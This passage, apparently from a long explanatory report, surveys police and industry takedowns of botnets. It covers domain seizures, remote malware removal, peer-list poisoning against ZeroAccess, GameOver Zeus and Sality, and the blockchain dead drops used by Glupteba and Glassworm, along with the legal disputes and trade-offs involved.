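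Qakbot, which also sold access to infected machines, seems to have suffered more lasting damage. Microsoft described the Qakbot campaign it found in December 2023 as low in volume. But Cisco's researchers found that the people behind Qakbot had started distributing different malware shortly before the takedown and continued afterwards.

Lumma recovered fastest, judging by the number of accounts it was targeting, as measured by the security company Trend Micro. Lumma's activity fell again that autumn after someone published personal details of its alleged staff, and customers moved to competitors such as StealC.

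Operation Endgame, a series of international police actions that began in 2024 against the programs criminals use to get into other people's computers, later targeted StealC. Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, gives Europol's totals of 235 servers and 257 domains for the action announced on 12 November 2026. That action targeted StealC, a remote-control program called CastleRAT, and Gootloader, which spread through fake legal documents on hacked websites. CastleRAT accounted for 120 of the servers and Gootloader for 218 of the domains.

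The action was more gradual than the total suggests. In Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026), the Dutch police say they had been watching for new StealC servers since a takedown in June. By November, 102 servers had been taken down, 80 of them through the work of the Dutch police. If all of these date from after the June operation, as the announcement implies, the authorities were removing about five a week, and StealC's operators or customers were evidently still setting up new ones. Continuous pursuit may work better than a single seizure, but there are no figures yet on whether StealC infections fell.

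### Incomplete seizures and operators' responses

Some takedowns missed some of the domains the operators were using. Nadji and colleagues checked three of Microsoft's operations by comparing lookups of the targeted names with lookups of other suspicious names on the same machines. The September 2011 action against Kelihos, a spam botnet, did well on this test, and lookups of the listed names stopped that day. But Kelihos also had a peer-to-peer backup channel, and new versions appeared soon afterwards.

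The weakest result was for 3322.org, a Chinese service that offered free web addresses and had attracted many criminals. Microsoft took control of the whole domain in September 2012 and redirected the addresses it considered malicious. The researchers linked a larger set of addresses to malware, and that set received nearly 14 times as many lookups a day as the ones Microsoft redirected. These figures come from customers of one North American internet provider, so the ratio may have been different elsewhere.

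In a March 2012 operation against the password-stealing malware Zeus, Microsoft began redirecting domains before the date in the court order and redirected some that the order didn't list. It also appears to have taken some domains from a sinkhole run by another group of defenders.

Nadji and colleagues judged that defenders could probably disable 42 of 45 botnets active in April 2013 by seizing domains alone. They describe these 42 as having no contingency plan, but their data show that 17 of them had a fixed list of spare domains, which defenders would also have to find and seize. Of the other three botnets, two had a domain generation algorithm and one had a peer-to-peer backup. The researchers didn't test their prediction by taking any of the botnets down. The prediction also dates from a time when most operators saw little need for a backup, and each successful seizure gives operators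 a reason to add one.

Operators can respond very differently to a takedown, as Ife and colleagues found when they studied three malware operations. A 60-day sinkholing campaign targeted Dridex, which stole banking passwords, from October 2015. Dridex used more servers and domains throughout that period, in up to 35 countries, and didn't begin to shrink until the following March. One explanation is that police were redirecting the command servers while the operators were spreading the malware from different ones. Police had also arrested one of the operators in August, which gave the others plenty of warning. Activity by Dorkbot, a worm that spread through USB sticks and messaging programs, dropped sharply after a seizure in December 2015 but soon recovered.

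Upatre, a program that installed other malware, declined for several weeks after Russian police arrested members of a gang that relied on it. It had mostly spread through email services, but in April 2016 it started to use addresses that looked computer-generated, and the researchers found 139 of them on a single day. The change may have been a response to the arrests, but it came five months later, and the researchers couldn't rule out other reasons.

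### Ordering bots to delete the malware

Bots are built to download and run what their command server sends, so whoever takes over the server can often do more than leave them idle. If the bots accept the messages, police can use the malware's own commands to shut it down, or send an "update" that removes it. Conficker's bots, like Nugache's, accepted only what their operators had signed, so the people running the sinkholes couldn't have used them to delete anything.

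The FBI first used this method in April 2011 against Coreflood, a botnet that had infected more than two million computers to steal banking details. The government seized its servers and domains and, under a civil restraining order, set up a substitute server that sent infected machines in the United States a command to stop running the malware. The malware started again whenever someone restarted the computer, so the server had to repeat the command each time. Within about ten days, daily contacts from American bots had fallen from nearly 800,000 to under 100,000. The FBI sent a command to uninstall Coreflood only to computers whose owners had agreed in writing, about 19,000 machines belonging to 24 organizations and other victims.

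Later operations went further and changed the software on infected machines without asking the owners. In January 2021 police replaced the Emotet program on its servers with their own file, which the bots fetched as a normal update. The file cut the bots off from the operators and was set to uninstall Emotet on 25 April. In August 2023 the FBI redirected Qakbot's traffic to its own servers, which sent the bots a command to download an uninstaller. The FBI had identified more than 700,000 infected machines, over 200,000 of them in the United States. It probably cleaned fewer, since some would have been switched off or out of reach.

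PlugX, a spying tool, had a built-in self-delete command. A group that the Justice Department links to the Chinese government had used a version that spread through USB sticks. The French security company Sekoia took control of an abandoned internet address that the infected machines still contacted, and worked out how to send them the command. French police started removing PlugX in July 2024. The FBI obtained the first of nine warrants for the American machines in August 2024, and had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks by January 2025.

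Investigators in the Gootloader operation also removed malware remotely, but from hacked web servers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), they cleaned over 100 servers with a court's permission. The Dutch police count 681 cleaned websites; one server can host many sites, which may account for the difference. Gootloader had also infected at least 25,000 computers, and the authorities relied on the Shadowserver Foundation and internet providers to help warn the computers' owners.

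The main objection to remote removal is that the police are changing computers that belong to people who aren't suspected of anything, usually without their knowledge, so the owners can't object beforehand. When the FBI acted against Coreflood, the technology director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that nobody could be sure what the command would do on other people's machines and that it might break an important one. An infected computer could be running hospital equipment, for example. The group later opposed the change to Rule 41, partly because it lets one judge approve hacking a very large number of computers.

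Supporters reply that criminals already control these machines and that warning the owners often achieves little. The slow cleanup of Conficker supports the second point. The risk also depends on what the police send. PlugX's own delete command removed only PlugX's files, and the FBI tested it first. A program written by the police needs more scrutiny because they could make it do almost anything.

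Remote removal has limits even when it works. The Emotet and Qakbot uninstallers didn't remove other malware, including anything Emotet or Qakbot had installed, or repair the weakness that had let the attackers in. Botnets also span national borders, and a US warrant doesn't settle whether the FBI may alter a computer in another country. For PlugX, the French authorities offered the removal method to other governments so that each could decide whether to clean the machines on its own territory.

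### The No-IP seizure

Seizing a domain that criminals share with other people can do serious harm. No-IP, a company in Nevada, gives each user a name under one of its domains, and the name keeps working when the user's internet provider changes their IP address. People use these names to reach a security camera or a small server at home. Anyone who seizes one of the domains also gets every user's name under it.

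On 30 June 2014 Microsoft took control of more than 20 of No-IP's domains under a restraining order that a federal court had granted without hearing from No-IP. Microsoft was targeting two families of malware whose operators used over 18,000 No-IP names. It planned to redirect those names to a sinkhole and leave all the others working, but large numbers of legitimate names stopped working. By No-IP's count, the outage affected 1.8 million customers and about four million names, fewer than one in 200 of which were Microsoft's targets. No-IP said that Microsoft's servers couldn't handle the traffic. Microsoft blamed a technical error and said it had fixed the problem quickly, but No-IP's customers went on reporting failures.

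Microsoft gave the domains back within days, and in a settlement on 9 July it accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals. No-IP complained that Microsoft had never contacted it beforehand, and said its abuse staff would have closed the accounts. The usual reason for secrecy is that the defendant might warn the operators or move the servers. That reason is good when the defendant is the operator, but weak when the defendant is a legitimate American company that could have disabled the names itself.

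Two years before it cut off innocent users at No-IP, Microsoft had used the same method on 3322.org and made the opposite error, letting most of the suspicious names through. Nadji and colleagues propose estimating the harm to innocent users in advance by counting the daily lookups of the extra names that a broader seizure would catch. For 3322.org, seizing every name on the suspect machines would have affected about 21 million more lookups a day at that one internet provider than Microsoft's seizure did. This is an upper limit on the harm, since many of those lookups came from bots, but a judge could still use it to compare a narrow order with a broad one before signing either.

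## Cutting off peer-to-peer botnets by corrupting their peer lists

A peer-to-peer botnet has no command server to seize, so defenders can either remove infected machines until the rest can no longer reach each other, or attack the connections between machines. Removal would usually mean cleaning most of the botnet.

### Removing machines at random

Suppose that two machines have a link if one has the other on its peer list, and that messages can travel both ways. An order spreads widely only if each machine that receives it can pass it to more than one new machine on average. To work out that average, pick a link at random and look at the machine at its end. Machines with many links are at the end of more of them, so this machine probably has more links than a typical one. On average it has k, which is the mean of the squared number of links divided by the mean number. The order arrived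 by one of these, which leaves k − 1. If defenders have removed a fraction f of all machines at random, only (1 − f)(k − 1) of the remaining links lead to a working machine. The network breaks into small fragments once this figure falls to 1, so the fraction they have to remove is

f = 1 − 1/(k − 1).

Physicists call this the percolation threshold. Reuven Cohen and colleagues published the formula in 2000, in a study of the internet's resilience to random breakdowns. If machines link up at random and average 4 links each, the mean of the squared link counts is 4² + 4 = 20. Then k is 20/4 = 5, and f is 1 − 1/(5 − 1), or 75%. With an average of 50 links, a realistic length for a peer list, f is 98%.

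The result changes if some machines have many more links than others and defenders can choose which ones to remove. In a hypothetical network where 90% of the machines have 2 links and the other 10% have 22, the average is still 4, but k is 13. Defenders removing machines at random would have to remove about 92% of them to break up the network. If they targeted only the well-connected ones, they would have to remove just 9.5% of all machines.

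Real botnets are uneven in a similar way. Many infected computers are behind a firewall or home router that blocks incoming connections, so they can contact other bots but other bots can't contact them. They depend on super peers, bots that anyone on the internet can reach and that relay messages for the rest. Rossow and colleagues found that between 60% and 87% of the bots they listed were behind firewalls or similar barriers, so the networks depended on the remaining 13% to 40% to stay connected.

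Even targeted removal would be hard to carry out. The super peers are mostly other people's computers, in many countries, and the slow cleanup of Conficker shows how long it can take to get owners to act. The formula also assumes that the network doesn't change, but bots replace neighbours that stop answering. Defenders would have to remove machines faster than the remaining bots could find new neighbours and the malware could infect new machines.

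### How defenders take over a peer list

Each entry in a peer list contains another bot's address and often an identification number, a score or the time of the last contact. Each bot regularly sends a short message to the machines on its list and eventually deletes those that don't answer. If the list gets too short, the bot asks its neighbours for some of their entries. This routine keeps the botnet connected when owners switch their computers off. Defenders can use the same routine to break up the botnet, because a bot has to cooperate with other peers and can't tell which are genuine.

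The defenders reverse-engineer the malware to learn its message format and encryption. They then write a program that can exchange messages with the bots but has none of the malware's criminal functions, and run it on their own servers. Each server contacts some known bots as a new peer, and the bots add it to their peer lists. A bot may first check that it can reach the server, but the server passes this check easily.

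When a bot asks one of these servers for more peers, the server returns only the addresses of the defenders' other servers. The bot may pass these addresses on to neighbouring bots, so the botnet itself helps spread them.

Defenders have to remove the real entries as well as add false ones, because a bot with one working neighbour can still receive orders through it. The method depends on the malware. If a full list drops its oldest entry to make room, defenders can keep sending new ones. If a new entry overwrites an old one with the same identification number, they can send that number with a different address. They can also wait for real peers to go offline and then fill the gaps with false entries. Rossow and colleagues describe each replacement as deleting one link and inserting another.

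The defenders can't contact bots behind firewalls, but these bots regularly contact the super peers on their lists to ask for new addresses. Once the defenders have corrupted the super peers' lists, the super peers hand out the defenders' addresses too. A firewalled bot then contacts one of the defenders' servers, and the firewall lets the reply through because the bot started the exchange.

In an invented example of how quickly this might work, bots update their peer lists every 40 minutes, and defenders replace 10% of the remaining real entries in each cycle. After n cycles, 0.9ⁿ of the original real entries remain. About half are gone after 7 cycles (4 hours and 40 minutes), and 99% are gone after 44 cycles (about 29 hours).

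A bot with 1,000 entries would still have about ten real ones at that point, any of which might connect it to the operator. It would take 66 cycles, or 44 hours, for the average list to fall below one real entry. The defenders also have to stop real addresses from coming back. If bots restored just 1% of the false entries to real ones in each cycle, the share of real entries would level off at about 9%. Computers switched off overnight would slow the process further because they miss cycles.

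If the attack succeeds, the bots end up connected only to the sinkhole. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet*, which describes an operation against a spam botnet, calls this turning a peer-to-peer network into a centralized one. Defenders can instead partition the botnet, splitting it into groups too small or isolated to be useful. The advantage of sinkholing is that it also lets defenders see which machines are infected.

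### Tests on live botnets

In the 2013 survey from the first section, Rossow and colleagues tried these methods on live botnets. Four families were active in November 2012: Kelihos, Sality, ZeroAccess and the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, better known as GameOver Zeus. They made up eleven separate botnets, because machines with the same malware can belong to networks that never exchange messages. The researchers left out Conficker C, which used its peer-to-peer connections only as a backup.

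The researchers counted the bots in two ways. The first was crawling, described in the first section, which follows peer lists from bot to bot. A crawler can't contact bots behind firewalls, and it can't check whether the addresses it fails to contact belong to real bots. The second was to get a machine called a sensor onto the bots' peer lists and wait for bots to contact it. Sensors found many more machines because they also detect bots behind firewalls. *P2P botnets much larger than they seemed* (TimW, 2013), a short news item about research using such sensors, reports more than a million infected computers each for ZeroAccess and Sality and about 200,000 for Zeus.

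Getting a sensor onto the peer lists is also the first half of an attack, so the census partly tested the botnets' defences. Sality and Zeus were better defended than the others. Sality's bots gave each peer a reputation score, which made it harder for a newcomer to displace established peers. Zeus bots automatically blocked any machine that contacted them too aggressively, as a sinkhole would if it were set to work quickly. The researchers also found that several botnets could use a backup channel to recover from an attack that had at first succeeded.

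ZeroAccess was one of the longest-surviving families even though it was relatively easy to sinkhole, so its survival was poor evidence of a strong design. It may have lasted because nobody had seriously tried to stop it. The same caution applies to Sality, which had been running for years by then and would run for many more.

An older botnet, Storm, which appeared in 2007, had a different weakness. Its bots looked up each new order in a distributed hash table like BitTorrent's, under a number they calculated from the time. Anyone who worked out the calculation could store something else under those numbers, and researchers showed that this could in principle disable the botnet. All the later families in the survey passed messages from neighbour to neighbour instead. They avoided this attack, but defenders could still corrupt their peer lists.

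### ZeroAccess

ZeroAccess installed programs that made money for its operators, mainly by faking clicks on online advertisements. The Next Web's *Microsoft, Europol, and FBI disrupt ZeroAccess botnet which infected 2 million PCs* (2013) puts the cost to advertisers at more than $2.7 million a month.

Two separate operations attacked ZeroAccess in 2013. Symantec had found a way to corrupt the botnet's peer lists and was preparing to use it when the operators began distributing a fixed version at the end of June. Symantec started on 16 July, before the update had reached every bot, and detached more than half a million of about 1.9 million machines. In its tests, a new bot usually lost contact with the real network within about five minutes. The operators kept most of the botnet because the remaining machines had the fixed version or were in networks that Symantec couldn't reach this way.

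In December, Microsoft targeted the servers that controlled which advertisements the bots clicked. It filed a civil suit and got a court order to block traffic between American computers and 18 internet addresses, while European police seized servers. The peer-to-peer network remained intact, and within a day the operators used it to send the bots new instructions. Microsoft and the German police tracked down the new servers. The operators then sent an update containing the words "WHITE FLAG", which Microsoft took as a surrender.

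The surrender lasted a few months at most. The security company Dell SecureWorks saw the botnet resume click fraud in March 2014, stop in July and start again in January 2015. By then it was much smaller, with about 55,000 internet addresses observed over nine days. Disrupting the fraud had evidently cost the operators money, but they could still reach the bots whenever they wanted to try again.

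### GameOver Zeus and Operation Tovar

GameOver Zeus stole online banking passwords, and the FBI blamed it for losses of more than $100 million. Its developers designed it to survive the kind of seizures that had repeatedly disrupted the earlier, server-run versions of Zeus. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), a study of a Dutch programme for cleaning infected computers, describes how the network was organized. Ordinary bots exchanged peer lists. The operators appointed some bots as proxies, and the others fetched commands from these proxies and sent them stolen data. A bot that lost touch with the peer network could fall back on a domain generation algorithm that produced 1,000 names a week.

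Because of this fallback, corrupting the peer lists alone could work only temporarily. An isolated bot would start looking up the generated names, and the operators could register one of them and send the bot a fresh list of real peers. The operators could also fight back from their own servers behind the proxies while the lists were still changing.

Operation Tovar, which began at the end of May 2014, therefore attacked all three parts together. The defenders spread a peer list that led the bots to their sinkhole. A federal court in Pittsburgh let the authorities redirect the generated domain names, and ordered large American internet providers to block the ones ending in .ru, which it couldn't redirect. Police in several countries seized servers. CrowdStrike, which took part, says that disrupting the operators' own systems was meant to keep them from regaining control in the first few hours.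 The operation also targeted CryptoLocker, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded payment. CryptoLocker had to contact a server before it could encrypt anything, so taking over the domain names it generated was enough to keep it from encrypting more files.

This worked much better than either action against ZeroAccess. In July 2014 the Justice Department told the court that all or nearly all of the active bots were communicating only with the government's substitute server. The number of infected machines had fallen by 31% as providers and owners cleaned them. CrowdStrike said it had isolated more than two million machines, well above the FBI's estimate of 500,000 to one million infections. CrowdStrike may have counted internet addresses rather than machines, or included machines infected only with CryptoLocker.

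Isolating the bots also made their fallback domains easier to deal with. Conficker's operators could respond to domain blocking by sending their bots a new algorithm with a much longer list, but the operators of GameOver Zeus couldn't update bots they had lost. The number of names the defenders had to cover therefore stayed at about 52,000 a year, roughly what Conficker C generated in a day.

On 10 July the security company Malcovery reported a new version of GameOver Zeus, spreading through spam. It had no peer-to-peer network and relied on a new domain generation algorithm. The people behind it had to infect machines from scratch, and it stayed small. Over three weeks, sinkholes run by Arbor Networks received connections from about 12,000 internet addresses. Takedowns don't always push builders towards more decentralized designs. After losing one of the most sophisticated peer-to-peer botnets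 of its time, whoever released this version went back to a simpler, more centralized design.

### Sality

Sality began in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files and spread when people copied them. Its first peer-to-peer network appeared in 2008. Rossow and colleagues distinguish two Sality networks, versions three and four, which used the same protocol but had no contact with each other. Version four fixed a serious flaw in how bots downloaded files. According to a CrowdStrike profile, the botnet grew considerably from the summer of 2017, when it started using EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers.

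The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that Europol had been helping national forces find and remove Sality's infrastructure since 2017. Those removals evidently didn't stop the botnet, presumably because the operator could announce new download addresses through the peers.

The operation of 31 August 2026 targeted the peers themselves. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Sality Botnet Disruption Operation* (2026) describes two networks with over 15,000 infected machines in total. Each bot kept a list of super peers and checked them about every 40 minutes. Bots behind firewalls relied on these checks to learn where to download programs. The bots accepted new peers without proof of who ran them.

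Their main protection was the reputation score that Rossow and colleagues had identified as an obstacle in 2013. A peer's score rose when it answered and fell when it didn't, which helped the bots keep reliable neighbours and made it hard to flood their lists with new entries. But the score measured only whether a machine answered, so defenders could earn a good one by running servers that always did. Home computers often lose points because their owners turn them off, so over a long enough period the scoring system would probably have favoured the defenders' servers over genuine bots.

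The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* reports that CrowdStrike put false information into Sality's super peer lists until the infected machines lost contact with each other and with the operator. Tillmann Werner, who worked on the operation, also co-wrote the 2013 survey. He told Reuters that the operation was the most complex botnet takeover the company had conducted and had required extensive reverse engineering.

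At the same time, police seized the domains that hosted Sality's programs. Without the seizures, bots that already had a download address could have kept using it after they lost their peers, and the operator might have put a new program there with a new list of peers. Some bots could also pass programs directly to one another, which seizing websites couldn't prevent. In the weeks before the operation, the partners held weekly calls to coordinate the seizures with the attack on the peer lists.

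The isolated bots now send messages to a CrowdStrike server, which the company calls a lighthouse. Company network administrators can look for this traffic to find infected machines. The sinkhole has to stay up because Sality spreads through infected files without needing orders. A newly infected computer starts with the peer addresses that came with the file, and it is safer if those lead to machines whose peer lists the defenders have already corrupted.

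Sality had already shrunk by about 98% from its peak, to 15,000 machines, before the takedown, presumably in large part because people replaced or cleaned old computers. CyberScoop's *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* reports a total of 11 million infected devices, but Europol's 11 million is a count of internet addresses.

Even the number of machines infected at the takedown isn't entirely certain. In *Sality Botnet Disrupted, but Infected PCs Still Need Cleanup*, Smith reports more than 33,000, citing CrowdStrike's account as of 4 September. CrowdStrike may have revised its count as more bots called in, but the total would still be a small fraction of the peak. Sality therefore shows that the method can defeat a reputation system, but GameOver Zeus is better evidence that it works on a very large botnet.

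CrowdStrike says the operator can't recover the botnet. This is plausible for the isolated machines, since the operator has no remaining channel to them, but CrowdStrike is judging its own attack. As of early December 2026, there was no public report that the operator had regained any of them. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Media Coverage*, a list of news stories involving the organization, has none about Sality between 12 October and 26 November. The lack of coverage is only weak evidence against a recovery, because the press could easily miss a partial one in such a small botnet.

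The operator could also start again with new malware. The authorities announced no arrests and haven't named anyone, though CrowdStrike believes the operator is in the Russian region of Bashkortostan. CrowdStrike estimates that the clipboard program stole at least $150,000 in cryptocurrency. That could support one person with low costs, but it would be a small budget for building another botnet of this size. Other programs that Sality distributed may have earned more.

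### Why signatures didn't protect the network

Like Nugache's and Conficker's bots, Sality's bots checked for the operator's digital signature. They looked for it on the programs they downloaded, so although CrowdStrike could join the network, it couldn't send the bots its own uninstaller.

The signature gave no protection against isolation because it proves who wrote a message but doesn't ensure that it gets delivered. Defenders don't need to forge anything, since their servers can receive genuine orders and not pass them on. A bot connected only to such servers gets no orders, and it can't tell whether they were withheld or the operator sent none.

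To keep defenders out, bots would have to authenticate their neighbours as well as their orders. The operator could, for example, sign a certificate for every approved super peer, and bots would then ignore the defenders' servers. But the operator would have to keep issuing certificates as new super peers replaced old ones, and the service that issued them would become a hub that defenders could try to seize or keep bots from reaching. If the service certified every infected machine automatically, defenders could infect computers of their own and collect as many certificates as they needed.

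John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, described the general problem in his 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*. Without a central authority to vouch for identities, one participant can almost always pose as many, unless each identity requires a resource that the participant can't easily multiply. A botnet could impose such a requirement by accepting only one peer from each block of neighbouring internet addresses, so that defenders would have to rent servers in many places, or by ignoring newcomers until they had been reachable for months. It could also trust only peers that had delivered new orders with a valid signature. That rule would be particularly awkward for defenders, who would have to help run the botnet before they could attack it, and a court or a company's lawyers might not allow that.

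All these rules would also hurt the botnet. A waiting period of several months would exclude most recently infected machines, and many of them would be cleaned or switched off before it ended. With fewer qualifying peers, more traffic would depend on a small group of super peers, which would bring back the weakness in the percolation example. A well-funded defender could still meet most of the requirements, given enough time. These rules might have made the attack on Sality too slow or expensive to be worthwhile for a botnet of 15,000 machines, but they couldn't have ruled it out.

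## Botnets that take their orders from blockchains and public services

Sality's bots lost contact with their operator because they relied on other bots to learn where to look. Some operators avoid this weakness by publishing their command server's address in a public place, such as a cryptocurrency's transaction record. Security researchers call this a dead drop, after the hiding places where spies leave messages for each other without meeting.

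### Directions that nobody can delete

A blockchain is a list of transactions that many computers store and check independently. Anyone can read the list, but nobody can remove a transaction once the network has accepted it. The sender has to sign each transaction with a private key, and can usually attach a short note. Bitcoin allows notes of up to 80 bytes, enough for a domain name.

To set up a dead drop, the operator builds the address of a cryptocurrency account into the malware, then sends a transaction from that account with the server's address, often encrypted, in the note. The bot looks up the latest transaction, decodes the note and connects to the server. If police seize the server, the operator rents another and sends a new transaction. This costs very little. Nozomi Networks, a security company, traced the Bitcoin accounts behind the Glupteba botnet and found that the main accounts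 from its first two campaigns held only $36 and $28 when the operators emptied them.

The blockchain holds only the address of an ordinary server, and orders, updates and stolen data still go through that server. Police can seize it, but they can't stop the operator from posting the address of a replacement for the bots to find.

The permanent record also helps investigators, because the botnet's operators can't delete it either. Nozomi searched the entire Bitcoin blockchain for notes it could decode with keys taken from copies of the malware, and recovered a dated history of Glupteba's servers from June 2019 to November 2022.

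### Glupteba's Bitcoin fallback

Glupteba spread mainly through pirated software. It stole passwords, mined cryptocurrency and rented out its victims' internet connections. Google estimated that it had infected more than a million Windows computers, according to Vumetric's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Russians Linked to Blockchain-based Glupteba Botnet* (2022). The bots normally contacted ordinary command servers and used the Bitcoin blockchain only if those servers didn't respond.

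In December 2021 Google sued two Russians it accused of running the Glupteba botnet, and worked with hosting companies and the network company Cloudflare to take down the botnet's servers. Google had also removed about 63 million Google Docs used to distribute the malware. Its *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* warned that the operators would probably try to regain control through Bitcoin.

They tried at once. Nozomi found new server addresses in Bitcoin notes from 7, 8 and 9 December, starting on the day Google announced its action. A few days later, some notes began to point to servers hidden behind Tor. The notes stopped at the end of the month and resumed in June 2022, from 17 accounts instead of four.

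Nozomi concluded that Google's action most likely hadn't severely damaged the botnet. Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* reports a 78% fall in infected machines over the year. Both could be right, because the number of Bitcoin accounts is a poor measure of the number of bots. The fallback let the operators start again, but it couldn't replace machines that owners had cleaned or discarded, and Google had made it harder to infect new ones. But the botnet didn't disappear. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes another Glupteba campaign from around November 2023.

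During the lawsuit, the defendants offered to hand over the botnet's private keys for $2 million, according to *Southern District of New York Issues Terminating Sanctions in Russian Cybercrime Botnet*, an account by Google's lawyers at King & Spalding. The judge found that Google had good reason to consider this extortion. According to SecurityWeek's *Glupteba Botnet Still Active Despite Google’s Disruption Efforts*, the defendants also wanted Google not to report them to the police, but Google reported the offer.

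With the keys, Google could have posted the address of its own sinkhole, and bots that checked Bitcoin would have gone there. But a private key is only a long number, so the sellers could have kept a copy. Since the bots follow the latest note, each side could have overridden the other's directions indefinitely. A key is therefore much more useful to defenders if nobody on the operator's side can still use it.

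### Glassworm's four channels

Glassworm's operators used more than one dead drop. They infected software developers' computers through code-editor add-ons and shared code packages, then used stolen passwords to put malicious code into more than 300 projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code.

The malware had four channels. It could read a server address from notes on the Solana blockchain, fetch settings from BitTorrent's DHT, or find directions in the titles of Google Calendar events. MITRE, a non-profit research organization, lists the calendar channel as a backup. The malware also connected directly to rented servers, which delivered the malicious programs.

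| Channel | Who could change the entry | Who delivered it to the bots | Whether anyone could delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solana notes | Holder of the account's private key | Companies that answer Solana queries | No |
| BitTorrent DHT | Holder of the signing key | BitTorrent users' computers | It lapses unless somebody renews it |
| Google Calendar | The account holder or Google | Google | Yes |
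| Rented servers | The operators or the hosting company | The hosting company | Yes |

Only the Solana notes were permanent. The operators changed the address often, about 50 times over the campaign according to a count cited in *GlassWASM* (Edwards, 2026). But they reused at least one server, which let researchers link one wave of infections to the previous one, according to Koi Security's *GlassWorm Goes Mac*.

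On 26 May 2026 at 14:00 UTC, CrowdStrike and its partners struck all four channels at once. If they had seized only the rented servers, the operators could have announced new ones through any of the dead drops. Bots could also have kept taking orders from servers they already knew if only the dead drops had been blocked. Through any channel that still worked, the operators could have sent the bots a new version of the malware with new dead drops, forcing the defenders to start again.

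The takedown was possible because the installed malware could look for orders in only a limited number of places. Defenders could extract the full list from captured copies, however hard each place was to shut down.

### Surrounding an entry in a DHT

Nobody can switch off BitTorrent's DHT, but defenders can make a single entry in it impossible to find. Each entry is stored on the machines whose numbers are closest to the entry's own number, called its key. In an eclipse attack, defenders surround the key with machines they control, so that every lookup ends at one of these machines, which returns no entry. The attacks on peer lists in the previous section are similar, but they surround a bot instead of an entry.

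In the earlier four-bit example, the machine closest to the entry 1011 was 1001, at distance 2. If defenders add a machine numbered 1010, at distance 1, lookups will lead to it instead. Real networks use 160-bit numbers, so even with ten million machines there are more than 10⁴¹ possible numbers for each machine, which leaves defenders plenty of numbers closer to the entry. They need several machines because the network stores copies of an entry on more than one machine.

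Glassworm's bots looked for BitTorrent entries under public keys built into the malware. Publishers can sign these entries, so defenders without the matching private key couldn't have forged one, but their machines could still withhold the genuine one. Those machines would have to stay running for as long as infected computers kept searching, since the operators could publish the entry again. Other BitTorrent users would hardly notice, because few other entries are so close to the public key.

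CrowdStrike appears to have used an eclipse attack, according to iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs*, but the company declined to explain how. CrowdStrike also said that several Solana accounts had been subject to a "takeover", but did not say whether it had obtained their private keys.

Infected machines now contact a server run by CrowdStrike, so the defenders must have found a way to redirect them. They may have posted a new Solana note with a captured key, Google may have changed the calendar entries, or a hosting company may have handed over a server. The public evidence doesn't show which. CrowdStrike had good reason to keep the method secret, since the operators could use the details to protect their next botnet, but the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the method would work against other malware. CrowdStrike's account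 also doesn't give the number of infected machines, so outsiders can't compare the takedown's scale with those of GameOver Zeus or Sality.

### The new variant in June

On 9 and 10 June, two weeks after the takedown, somebody uploaded malicious copies of two code-editor add-ons to Open VSX, a site that distributes such add-ons. Edwards, a researcher at the security company Socket, found that the copies read a server address from a Solana account in the same format as Glassworm. He attributed them to Glassworm's developer with medium confidence. Open VSX removed them quickly after Socket reported them. The server wasn't delivering further malware when Edwards tested it, so he couldn't establish what the attacker wanted to do.

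The earliest note in the new account dates from 23 May, three days before the takedown. If Edwards is right about the developer, the operators already had a replacement dead drop when CrowdStrike acted. CrowdStrike could still have cut off the existing bots, as it claims, because the new account could direct only machines with the new malware, which the operators had to infect from scratch.

CrowdStrike redirected an entire botnet that used Solana shortly before Security Point Break's *GlassWorm is Back as GlassWASM, Hiding in Open VSX Extensions* (2026) argued that such a channel leaves defenders with "nothing to sinkhole". That claim is therefore too strong. However, Adam Meyers, who leads the CrowdStrike team responsible, told CyberScoop that such operations may not eliminate a group but can make its work slower and more expensive (*CrowdStrike disrupts Glassworm botnet that preyed on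 open-source supply chain*).

### The companies between the bots and the blockchain

A full copy of the Bitcoin blockchain takes up hundreds of gigabytes, so bots query a company that stores one. Glupteba usually used Blockchain.com and Blockstream, while the June variant of Glassworm used a public gateway to Solana. Bots often depend on very few companies for access to the record, even if the record itself has no central server.

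Nozomi advises organizations to block blockchain websites on their own networks, which is reasonable for an office where nobody needs them. But Edwards marks the Solana gateway as one defenders shouldn't block, because many legitimate programs use it. A firewall can see that a computer is contacting the gateway, but because the connection is encrypted, it normally can't see which account the computer is asking about.

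The gateway company can see the account, so it could refuse to answer queries about it while still serving everyone else. This would do far less harm than blocking the whole service. But malware can switch to another gateway, and Glupteba had several providers available. Defenders would therefore need every provider on the malware's list to cooperate at about the same time. They would also need a reliable way to identify malicious accounts, since a mistake could stop someone from using their own money.

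### Kimwolf and the I2P network

Kimwolf's operators also used a blockchain dead drop, and they experimented with hiding their servers. The botnet appeared in late 2025 and spread to cheap Android television boxes and other household devices. It was closely related to an older botnet, Aisuru, and its operators rented it out for attacks that flood websites with traffic.

Estimates of its size vary. The Hacker News reports more than two million Android devices, while US prosecutors later put the figure at over a million. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* gives a range of one to four million for Aisuru and Kimwolf. Cloudflare linked them to a November 2025 attack that reached 31.4 terabits per second. The attack lasted 35 seconds and was nearly six times larger than the biggest of 2024.

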